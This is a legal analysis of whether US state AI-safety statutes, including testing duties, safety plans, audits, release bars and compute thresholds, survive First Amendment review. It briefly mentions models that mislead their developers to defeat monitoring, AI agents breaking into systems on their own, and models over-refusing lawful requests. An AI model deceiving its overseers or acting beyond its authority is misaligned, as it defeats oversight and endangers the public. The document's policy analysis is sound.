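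A protein-design model proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into a certain shape or bind to a certain target. A laboratory can order DNA that encodes the sequence, and the supplier's machines will build it without anyone understanding what the protein does. The model's output is therefore closer to the DVD program than to a recipe, even though several human decisions come between the design and any harm.

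Researchers would argue that they publish and discuss sequences, and that such information can be speech under Sorrell, the prescription records case. But the state is concerned with what the molecule does in a body, and would be just as concerned if the sequence went from the model to a synthesis machine without anyone seeing it. Evaluators can measure whether a designed protein is likely to work as a toxin without considering any opinion it conveys. Few protein-design models fall under the present state laws, which cover only general-purpose models. A general-purpose chatbot that designed a toxin and also explained to a beginner how to produce and spread it would raise a harder question.

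The broad reading of Johnson most threatens the state when a model gives a novice instructions for a pathogen, because the danger arises from the novice reading the instructions and following them. The state can say that the novice uses the model as a laboratory aid and that nobody is trying to change his opinions. It can also point out that its law excludes information the public can readily get elsewhere, so textbooks and ordinary discussion of disease are unaffected. But applying that exclusion means comparing the content of an answer with public sources, which a challenger would describe as regulation by content.

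Lawfare offers the state another defence, arguing that the capabilities listed in SB 1047 would almost certainly fall into categories of speech that the government may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime. That seems too confident when applied to a chatbot's answers. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. A chatbot's developer has no such intent, and most people who ask a chatbot about bacteria are students or curious.

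The randomized trial of novices in biology measured whether people could carry out laboratory work. A duty drafted to depend on such results would be less open to challenge under Reed than one that depended on a list of forbidden subjects. It would not fully avoid the objection under Johnson, since any improvement in the novices' performance would come from reading the model's answers.

The answer also depends on the type of duty. A testing duty makes a developer find out what a model can do and does not, by itself, suppress any answer. Under SB 53, the developer also decides in its own framework what follows from a bad result. A bar on release is more vulnerable to challenge, since a court would have to approve keeping a whole model from the public partly because of what it would tell someone. I expect judges to divide on whether such a bar is unrelated to suppressing expression. If they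 applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to defend the breadth of the rule as well as its purpose, and the wide safety margin that Salib thinks regulators need would be hard to justify.

A statute that required developers to test whether a model could shift votes, and to withhold the model if it could, would fail the third condition on either reading of Johnson. The harm would be that people changed their minds, and the state would have no reason to act if the model's arguments convinced no one. The test itself would amount to grading political speech by its effectiveness. A legislature could still forbid fraud, and the Supreme Court has said that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. SB 1047 and the three enacted laws avoid the problem because none of them lists persuasion as a harm.

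A court can strike down some applications of a statute and leave the rest intact. In Texas v. Johnson, the Supreme Court ruled on the state's flag-desecration law only as applied to political expression like Johnson's. A developer could likewise win a challenge to a duty covering instructions for making pathogens while the duty to test for autonomous cyberattacks remained in force.

### How Texas got the milder test

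The developer's argument from *Reed* weakened in 2025, when the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to a Texas age-verification law that plainly classified websites by content. To decide whether the law covered a website, an official had to judge whether its material appealed to sexual interest, depicted listed acts in a way that was offensive for minors, and lacked serious value for them.

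Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Texas may forbid the distribution of such material to children, and that the power to forbid something includes the ordinary means of enforcing the prohibition. States commonly ask for proof of age, for example from people who buy alcohol or firearms. So adults may see the material, but they "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", as SCOTUSblog quotes him. Thomas concluded that the burden on adults was incidental to regulating something the First Amendment does not protect.

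Thomas added that strict scrutiny guards against censorship only if laws almost always fail it, so courts should not apply it to a type of law that people have long accepted. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the Court had applied a stricter test to a federal law in 2004, and saw signs of a possible shift in free-speech cases. Thomas distinguished the earlier cases by saying that the laws in them had banned the speech for adults as well. A law review casenote, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, criticises the decision as undermining basic First Amendment doctrine.

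A state could adapt Thomas's reasoning to AI by arguing that it may forbid people to help others build weapons of mass destruction, that testing and safeguards are ordinary ways to enforce the prohibition, and that delay for everyone else is incidental. Federal law gives the first claim some support. Since 1999 it has been a crime to teach someone to make such a weapon, either intending that they use it for a violent federal crime or knowing that they intend to.

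The comparison is incomplete because that crime depends on what the teacher knows or intends, and developers do not know who will ask for help or why. Texas could rely on *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Supreme Court let states keep sexual material from minors even if adults could buy it. There is no established category of technical knowledge that states may keep from the general public. There is also no long practice of testing a general-purpose source of text before people may use it, and Thomas relied heavily on practice. Under *Paxton*, a law can refer to content and still receive intermediate scrutiny, but the decision does not establish that a rule about dangerous instructions would.

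### Colorado's anti-discrimination duties

Colorado's first AI statute was more open to a First Amendment challenge than frontier safety duties are. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law defined the term as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but exempted differential treatment meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

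On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, over the state's AI Act in *X.AI v. Weiser*. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the company would have to alter its chatbot Grok to fit the state's opinions about race, and that the law's exception showed which opinions those were. It also objected to the disclosures the law required. The law firm Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) notes that xAI also raised its users' right to receive information and three claims that did not rest on the First Amendment. The Justice Department joined the suit later in April. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that a department official said laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

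Colorado had a reasonable answer on O'Brien's third condition. A lender who turns someone down because of race causes a loss that does not depend on anyone's message, and antidiscrimination laws usually regulate such conduct. That answer works best for a system that scores loan applications and less well for a general chatbot that also discusses race and history. The law's exception also helped xAI because it approved some reasons for unequal treatment and not others.

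The safety laws have no comparable exception. A developer's duties under SB 53 do not change with the politics of its model. If xAI won because Colorado had favoured a viewpoint, the safety laws would be largely unaffected. They would be at greater risk if a court accepted xAI's broader theory, that a state compels speech whenever it makes a developer change what a model says. A duty to train a model to refuse requests for weapons could then be challenged on the same ground. SB 1047, which required safeguards, would be more vulnerable than the enacted laws, which mostly hold developers to plans they wrote themselves.

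No court has decided between these theories. On 27 April 2026 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an order, requested by both sides, that barred Weiser from starting to enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state may not later penalise or investigate violations from that period. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order also covers the law that replaced SB 24-205, and does not invalidate either law.

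Colorado passed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May, before the original had taken effect. The new statute drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From 1 January 2027, developers must instead tell businesses how a decision-making system works and what its limitations are. Those businesses must tell people when they use such a system and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The change removes the target of xAI's best argument. The remaining dispute is mostly about compelled disclosure, which the O'Brien test does not govern.

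Colorado adopted final regulations in late November. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (27 November 2026), from the law firm Moore & Van Allen, says that xAI then had 28 days to file a motion for an injunction and could amend its complaint, but might do neither. The Attorney General cannot enforce the new law until the court rules on such a motion.

xAI has also challenged a law about what a model's pictures show. Minnesota banned technology that generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts that were not in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI called the ban a content-based restriction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal court refused a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. The ruling does little to settle how courts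 will treat rules about AI output, but the Minnesota law is a useful comparison for drafters. An official must look at an image to know whether it breaks the rule, whereas an official can tell that an AI agent has disabled a power station without reading anything it wrote.

### Wording that would bring strict scrutiny

A legislature can weaken its position by adding a general phrase to a careful list of harms. The version of SB 1047 described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) listed weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, then added "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". The final bill kept a similar clause.

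An official could try to read a catch-all clause to include a flood of propaganda before an election. The committee's analysis would give that reading some support, because its opening summary lists spreading misinformation and subverting democracy among the harmful uses of AI, and it later quotes an open letter's question about whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda. Courts usually read general words at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind, so a judge would probably confine the clause to physical and financial harm. A drafter can avoid the argument by limiting the clause to death, bodily injury and damage to property, or by leaving it out, as California did in SB 53.

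"Manipulation" is riskier because it refers to an effect on someone's mind. People often call persuasion manipulation when they dislike the result, and an official enforcing the word would have to decide which arguments were fair. A statute could use narrower terms that the law already defines, such as fraud, impersonation or threats. "Deception" is safer in the reporting rules of the enacted laws, where it refers to a model that misleads its own developer to defeat monitoring. The state's concern there is losing control of the model, and nobody's political opinions are at stake.

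California's SB 1119, a separate law on chatbots and minors that takes effect mainly in July 2027, contains wording that a safety statute should not borrow. For example, it restricts "excessive praise or flattery" and requires companies to limit the risk of severe emotional harm to children. FIRE, which opposes the law, asks how anyone can tell when praise becomes excessive. It contrasts such rules with a toymaker's responsibility for choking hazards, and says that regulating physical hazards clearly differs from suppressing speech. A state whose safety law deals only with physical hazards could cite that concession from a critic of AI regulation. Protecting children might justify SB 1119's wording in some applications, but a law about catastrophic risk could not rely on that interest.

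A developer's own plan could also bring a speech-related harm under a safety law. OpenAI's first published safety framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. If a company made a similar promise in the framework it files under SB 53 or a law like it, an Attorney General who sued over a breach would be asking a court to penalise the company for releasing a model that was too persuasive. The company could reply that the statute covers only the catastrophic risks it defines. A judge would have good reason to accept that reading, because it would keep the state from enforcing limits on political argument.

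## Whether testing and protocol duties burden more speech than necessary

A safety law limited to physical and financial harm has a fair chance of meeting O'Brien's third condition. A court would then turn to the fourth, which requires that the restriction on speech be "no greater than is essential." Since *Ward*, courts have read that phrase to forbid only rules that burden substantially more speech than necessary to achieve their purpose.

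### The buffer zones in Massachusetts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) is the leading case on what the government must prove. In 2007 Massachusetts made it a crime to stand on a public road or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway. The law exempted clinic employees and a few other groups. Eleanor McCullen tried to hold quiet conversations with women arriving at a Boston clinic, but she often could not tell patients from passers-by before they reached the buffer zone. When she did start a conversation outside the zone, she had to stop at the painted line marking its edge. Another counsellor estimated that she had persuaded about 100 women in the years before the zones and none afterwards.

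All nine justices voted against Massachusetts's buffer-zone law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCullen v. Coakley*, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of only five. He held that the law was content-neutral and that public safety and access to clinics were significant interests, but that the law burdened substantially more speech than necessary to serve them. Massachusetts already had a statute against deliberately blocking a clinic's entrance, yet it could not name one prosecution under such laws in at least 17 years. The last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. It could have adopted an ordinance like New York City's, which bars following and harassing people within 15 feet of a clinic, or let the police order crowds to disperse. The evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, but the zones surrounded clinics across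 the state.

A police captain told the legislature that fixed zones would make his officers' job "so much easier". Roberts replied that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". Massachusetts had not seriously tried the tools it already had or shown that it considered methods that worked elsewhere.

It is less clear how a government must prove that milder tools would fail. In *Reynolds v. Middleton* (2015), about a Virginia county's ban on soliciting in roadways, the Fourth Circuit required proof that the county had actually tried other methods. On that reading, a state could hardly ever pass the first law against a new danger. Roberts's words leave room for a legislature that weighed other methods without trying them. That approach is better suited to laws meant to prevent a catastrophe, because testing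 a milder method would risk letting one happen.

Roberts also explained why the Court had upheld a 100-foot campaign-free zone around polling places in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992). Voter intimidation is hard to detect, and Tennessee generally kept police away from the polls, so ordinary prosecutions would have missed much of it. People who block a clinic door do it in plain view. The state's best argument for requiring tests is that a dangerous capability in an AI model is more like voter intimidation, because outsiders cannot see it and the developer may not know of it until someone tests for it.

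### In-house testing

Testing takes time and money, but it removes nothing from the model's eventual output. SB 53 sets no waiting period and lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so the length of the delay depends mostly on the developer's own procedures.

To prove a serious burden, a developer would need evidence as concrete as the counsellors' testimony, for example that testing delayed a launch by months or was so expensive that the developer abandoned a model. Official analyses of the bills are of little help. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates that California's Justice Department would spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff positions and outside consultants, but it gives no figure for developers. The state's enforcement costs do not burden anyone's speech, so the estimate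 is not evidence for or against a serious burden.

In its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly's privacy committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". It reasoned that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million in computing power, and that the risk assessments resembled national guidelines and procedures the developers already claimed to follow. The committee was defending the bill and did not measure the burden, but a developer would find its argument awkward to rebut, because it would have to tell a court that the law forces it to do what it has told the public it already does. Even for a company that barely meets SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a testing programme costing $5 million would take 1 per cent of a year's revenue.

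Opponents argue more persuasively that a duty to test might make tests worse. Jess Miers (2024), a law professor who criticized SB 1047 on the blog Techdirt, wrote that red teaming works best in private, where a company can admit flaws and fix them quickly. If each flaw it finds may bring liability and further delay, the company may look less hard. If she were right, the duty would burden speech without serving the state's interest. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring a developer to carry out the assessment and keep records that would let others repeat it. Her objection is stronger against SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests. A July 2025 amendment would have given them a reason to choose easy ones, because it required them to report to the state whenever a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The enacted law omits that requirement.

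### A safety plan the developer must follow

A protocol duty can restrict speech as well as take time. If a company promises in its plan that its model will refuse to discuss ways of making a virus more contagious, a virologist with a good reason to ask will be refused, as a terrorist would be.

Under SB 53, however, developers choose their own safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company that wants its model to keep answering virologists could instead promise to monitor suspicious accounts or verify the identity of users in sensitive fields. It may also change its plan if it publishes and justifies the change, so the remaining burden is to follow the plan while it is in effect.

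A court would probably find that a flexible duty to follow a safety plan burdens little speech. That flexibility also makes it harder to say how much the duty improves safety. This uncertainty does not invalidate the duty under *Ward*, because even a modest plan does more if the company must follow it. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would have improved safety more but imposed a greater burden.

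### The yearly outside audit

Illinois's yearly audit does not delay a model's release. California's SB 1047 would have been much more burdensome under amendments the privacy committee proposed in June 2024. Starting in 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill kept a yearly audit but dropped the certificate.

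A challenger could use *McCullen* against Illinois by pointing out that no other state requires such audits, much as no other state had fixed buffer zones. California considered requiring audits in SB 53, starting in 2030, but left them out. The law firm Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which had told state agencies to study outside verification before requiring it, but Illinois rejected that option.

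The comparison with Massachusetts is also weak because the buffer zones stopped conversations, whereas an audited company may release the same model and say the same things as before. *McCullen* compares how much speech each measure burdens, so a challenger cannot win by showing only that an audit costs more than a study. There is also little evidence about what audits would cost. StateScoop reports that a California Senate committee expected AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care, to cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, partly for audits. That estimate covers systems across all of state and local government, so it is a poor guide to what a dozen or so AI companies would pay to have their safety plans checked.

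The industry's more serious complaint is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits. Akerman agrees that the market is immature and that auditors have no widely recognised certification standards. *Ward* and *McCullen* both forbid a rule under which a substantial part of the burden on speech does nothing for the government's goal, and a requirement for uninformative audits could fail that test. Illinois can reply that its auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe, and that the industry has until 2028 to develop methods. This reply works only if the plans are specific. California's 2025 audit proposal addressed this problem by having the auditor also assess whether a developer's plan was clear enough to support any conclusion about its safety practices.

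Akerman also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's law, which makes it difficult to argue that the duty is extremely burdensome. But their support does not bind other developers, and a company may welcome a burden that its competitors must also bear.

### Collateral censorship

The greatest threat to speech may come from caution that no statute requires. Collateral censorship occurs when a company suppresses lawful speech to avoid being penalized for other people's words or for how they use its products. The Los Angeles bookseller in *Smith v. California* would have done this by stocking fewer books.

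An AI developer has a similar incentive. It may face an investigation and a fine if its model helps an attacker, but it loses at most a customer if the model refuses to tell a nursing student how a nerve agent affects the body. The less certain the developer is about what the law requires, the more cautious it will want to be. Miers objected on this ground to SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard and its catch-all clause on other grave harms, since a developer could never be confident it had ruled everything out.

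The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the same worry in 2026 about the House draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years. The draft would subject large developers to regular review by federally licensed outside verifiers. A developer that knowingly made an inaccurate statement about its risk management could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Cato fears that nominally voluntary federal standards, high compliance costs and verifiers with a reason to be strict would together push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech they treat as safe.

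Neither Cato nor Miers measures how many lawful requests a safety law would cause models to refuse. Measuring it would be difficult, because companies already train their models to refuse some requests for the sake of their reputation. A challenger would have to separate the law's effect from that existing caution, for example with internal messages in which lawyers told engineers to tighten the model's refusals because of the statute. The mechanism is plausible enough, though, that a careful legislature would draft against it:

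- It can list the harms it means, with numbers, and omit general phrases, as SB 53 does.
- It can exclude information that people can get elsewhere. The academics who advised Governor Newsom recommended asking whether a model adds to the risks that society already accepts from tools such as search engines.
- It can attach penalties to a missing test or a broken plan and attach none to any single answer. The three enacted laws largely follow this approach.
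- It can treat honest mistakes lightly. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have given a developer 30 days to correct an unknowing violation that endangered nobody.
- It can require official standards to be content-neutral and to suppress nothing beyond the listed catastrophic harms, as Cato suggests for the federal bill.

The exclusion for public information is the hardest of these to write. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The privacy committee thought this too generous to developers, because the law might not cover a robot that stabbed people if its maker could have used a knife instead. The committee replaced that test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, but called this solution imperfect because the information online might have come from another AI system. The exclusion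 will cover more information as models add text to the internet.

### The tools a challenger would prefer

Roberts compared the buffer zones with a list of milder measures. A developer's lawyers would do the same with a safety duty and would probably propose four alternatives.

Instead of imposing duties in advance, a state could let victims sue after they are hurt. This works tolerably well for ordinary injuries, because a company that expects to pay damages takes care, but it works badly for the harms in these laws. SB 53's damage threshold is $1 billion, twice the yearly revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying full damages has less reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Damages also cannot undo deaths. Even while vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

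Liability may not burden speech less than testing and protocol duties do. A developer facing unlimited damages for its model's output would have more reason to make the model refuse requests than one that has to run tests it chose and follow its own plan. Under *McCullen*, the state has to rebut only alternatives that burden substantially less speech, and it could argue that liability is not one of them.

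**Prosecution of misusers.** The California Chamber of Commerce argued against SB 1047 that liability should rest with the user who intends harm. Criminal law already forbids hacking and making biological weapons, and prosecuting those who do it burdens nobody else's speech. *McCullen* strongly favours this approach, but Roberts was describing offenders whom the police already recognised and could arrest when they returned the next Saturday. Someone planning a mass poisoning may be abroad or willing to die, and the police may not learn of the crime until there are casualties. When an AI agent breaks into a system on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, there may be no human who intended the crime. Prosecution therefore does not address the danger of losing control of a model, which SB 53 lists separately.

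A state could require only disclosure, making developers publish their safety practices and letting customers, journalists and rivals react. This is the alternative closest to existing law, and the academics who advised Newsom thought that published and verified safety practices could set off a "race to the top". They also thought disclosure insufficient without outside assessment, because a company can reveal only what it knows, and developers alone do not fully understand the risks of their models. A company that ran no tests would have no test results to report, and readers would learn little more than its intentions from a plan it had no duty to follow.

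Replacing a duty to test with a duty to disclose would also replace an incidental burden on speech with a direct one. After *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a developer that proposed disclosure as the less burdensome option could end up challenging it in a later case.

The challenger's best argument, at least for biology, is that the government could impose controls at the point of use instead. To make a virus from its genetic sequence, a person usually has to order DNA from a company, which can check the order against known pathogens and ask who the customer is. Such screening restricts purchases without restricting what a chatbot can say. The privacy committee's 2025 analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also helped them find DNA suppliers that might not screen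 orders.

The result suggests that screening has gaps worth closing, so a state that regulated AI models over pathogens without ever considering a screening requirement for DNA suppliers would look rather like Massachusetts with its unused statute. But the researchers behind the exercise proposed screening alongside outside tests of models before release, not as a replacement for them. Screening against lists also misses agents that are not yet listed. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules. Checks on purchases would also do little about cyberattacks.

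A challenger would argue that the alternatives should be considered together, and *McCullen* did consider several at once. Tort suits, criminal laws, published safety plans and DNA screening would together address much of the danger, but a state would still have no way to learn before release that a model can do something nobody expected. Testing fills that gap, and because it burdens so little speech, a court should be slow to call it excessive. The case for the protocol duty is nearly as strong. The case for audits depends more on evidence that auditors find things companies would otherwise miss or hide, and that evidence does not yet exist for AI.

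California is also in a good position to show that it considered milder measures. The governor vetoed a bill that included a ban on certain releases and a shutdown requirement, commissioned a study, and then signed a law with neither provision. New York and Illinois can cite that history, but a court may ask what their own legislatures considered.

### Why the release bar is harder to defend

A bar on release withholds all of a model's answers because some of them, or some of its actions, are dangerous. If a model can help someone build a chemical weapon, the bar also keeps it from people who want to check a contract or translate a letter. *McCullen* is a difficult precedent for such a bar, since the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that closed the sidewalks at every clinic because of crowds at one.

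An early draft of SB 1047 required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The privacy committee feared this might only require the company to try, so it changed the wording to a flat prohibition. The change made the duty easier to enforce but also increased the risk to speech, because a developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had made an honest effort.

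Lawfare defends the bar even if it means shelving a model until safety research catches up. Its writers would object if a state deliberately set impossible standards or rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them, but they saw neither in the bill. They compare the bar to a ban on fires in a dry year, but a fire ban ends when it rains. The bar could last a long time, since they said in 2024 that no reliable method stopped users from getting around a model's safeguards.

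The state's best reply is that SB 1047 barred release only while the risk remained unreasonable. A developer could remove the dangerous capability, offer it only to vetted users, or add safeguards and release the rest. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. The law allows release if those measures work, and if they fail, the state can show, as *McCullen* requires, that less restrictive alternatives were inadequate. Drafters could list these options in the statute so that a court would not have to infer them from the word "unreasonable".

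This reply does not help a developer that wants to publish its weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot vet those users. For an open-weight model, the prohibition may therefore amount to a complete ban on the chosen form of release. A state would need strong evidence that the particular model was dangerous and that controls at the point of use would not contain the harm.

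## Coverage by computing power and revenue

How much speech a safety duty burdens depends on whom it covers and what it requires. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and they reserve the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither figure measures danger directly, so a developer can argue that the computing threshold covers large models that could hurt nobody and misses small ones that could. A court applying intermediate scrutiny will treat these objections differently, because only the first is about speech that the law burdens for no purpose.

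### Counting training operations

An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can estimate its total from its hardware. If 25,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 after about 116 days. It can also work from the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model, a rough formula is:

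operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes during training. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process and about four more to correct the weights. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

This measure is attractive because a company can work it out before it starts training a model. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A test of a model's abilities does badly on the first criterion because nobody can run it until the model exists.

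Developers keep training a model after the original run, and SB 53 counts that later training toward the total. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26.

The wording is less clear when two companies share the work. A start-up might download weights that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. The finished model has also used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model. The start-up has not, so the law probably does not cover it. SB 1047 would have covered some companies that fine-tuned another developer's model, starting at 3 × 10^25 operations. New York's amended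 act exempts firms that only use, host or build applications on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Trade groups asked California to specify that developers are not responsible for versions of their models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such clause.

### Newsom's veto message

Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was largely how it determined which models to cover. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the key question as whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks. He thought the bill was too narrow because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, leaving the public with "a false sense of security". He also thought it was too broad because it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of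 a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

Defenders of the threshold reply that it only selects whom to examine. SB 1047 required developers to assess whether a covered model was dangerous, rather than presuming that it was, and barred a release only if the risk was unreasonable. Somebody has to evaluate a system before anyone can regulate it by its actual risks, and a legislature needs a simple way to decide which models to evaluate. The Institute for Law & AI says a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk the law addresses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi opposed regulating risky uses instead. He argued that if companies may build a powerful system carelessly, no rule about its uses can be enforced on the users, let alone on the system.

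This reply answers the objection about breadth well, but it is weaker on small, dangerous models, which a size threshold will never catch. Newsom's own position also shifted. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold and differs mostly in the consequence of crossing it, since it does not bar release.

### Large models that pose no danger

SB 53 covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations even if its performance is disappointing. It also covers a large model that knows little about virology or hacking because its developer removed both subjects from the training data. It excludes some very large systems, such as one built only to forecast the weather, because a covered model must be trained on broad data and suited to a wide range of tasks.

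*Ward* tolerates much of this imprecision. New York City put its own technician at the mixing board for every concert, including those of bands that had never been too loud. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Heffron v. International Society for Krishna Consciousness* (1981). Minnesota required anyone selling or handing out literature at its state fair to use a fixed booth. The Krishna society said that its own members would cause little congestion by walking around. The Court answered that the fair would have to give every other group the same freedom, and it judged the rule by the crowding that would result. A developer that expects its model to be harmless is in the society's position, and it also cannot know whether it is right until someone has tested the model.

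The burden on that developer is also small. It runs the tests it promised, publishes a summary showing that it found nothing alarming, and releases the model. A law that banned the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably fail for the same reason as the buffer zones in *McCullen*, because most of the speech it stopped would have posed no danger. SB 1047 avoided this problem by making its ban on release depend on risk. The computing threshold is a sound way to decide who must run tests, but exceeding it is not a reason to withhold a model.

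### Small models with the same abilities

Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls over time. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then a model equal to one that takes 10^26 operations today will need, after *t* years:

C = 10^26 / r^t

The table shows the result for a threefold and a sixfold fall.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
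|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

In two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using a ninth of the computing power at the slower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the faster rate.

The slower rate is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly 2.8-fold a year. Their uncertainty range for the halving time was five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, so a sixfold fall is slightly faster than the top of their range. They measured how well models predict text, and the computing power needed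 for a given level of skill at breaking into computers may not fall at the same pace.

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million in chip rental, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates put the run at around 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The example shows that the number of training operations is not always a reliable measure of a model's ability, though nobody has shown that either DeepSeek model could cause a catastrophe.

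Distillation widens the gap because a developer can train a smaller model on the output of a larger one until the two have similar abilities, and the operations that went into the larger model do not count toward the smaller one's total. The RAISE Act originally covered models made through distillation, as the National Law Review explained before the 2026 amendment took effect. The amended text adopted California's approach, which counts only the operations spent on the model itself.

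SB 53's total also leaves out the computing power a model uses when someone runs it, because the law counts only training and later modifications. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which takes many more operations per question and often gives better results on hard problems. A model slightly below the threshold stays below it no matter how much computing power it uses for this reasoning.

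Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, judged by a combined index of benchmarks. The estimate does not measure how many open-weight models fall below the computing threshold. The threshold covers a developer that keeps up by spending as much as the leaders, but it may not cover one that spends less and copies well. The short delay still matters because nobody can recall the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

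None of this makes the 10^26 line obsolete yet. The line fails only when developers can produce a dangerous ability, not just an impressive one, with fewer operations than that. Suppose the first model able to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack takes 10^27 operations. If the operations needed fall threefold each year, other developers could match it with 10^26 after about 25 months. If they fall sixfold, it would take about 15 months. Until then, the law would cover everyone able to train such a model from scratch, and the resulting tests could give warning before smaller developers caught up. Distillation might shorten the period considerably. Developers rarely publish their operation counts, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far above the line the most dangerous current models are.

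### How courts treat the gaps

The First Amendment does not require a legislature to address a whole problem at once. In *Members of the City Council v. Taxpayers for Vincent* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on posting signs on public property, such as utility poles, that was meant to reduce clutter. A political candidate's supporters objected that signs on private property were just as ugly and remained legal, but the Court reasoned that fewer signs on public property still meant less clutter. The Court made the same point more recently in *TikTok*.

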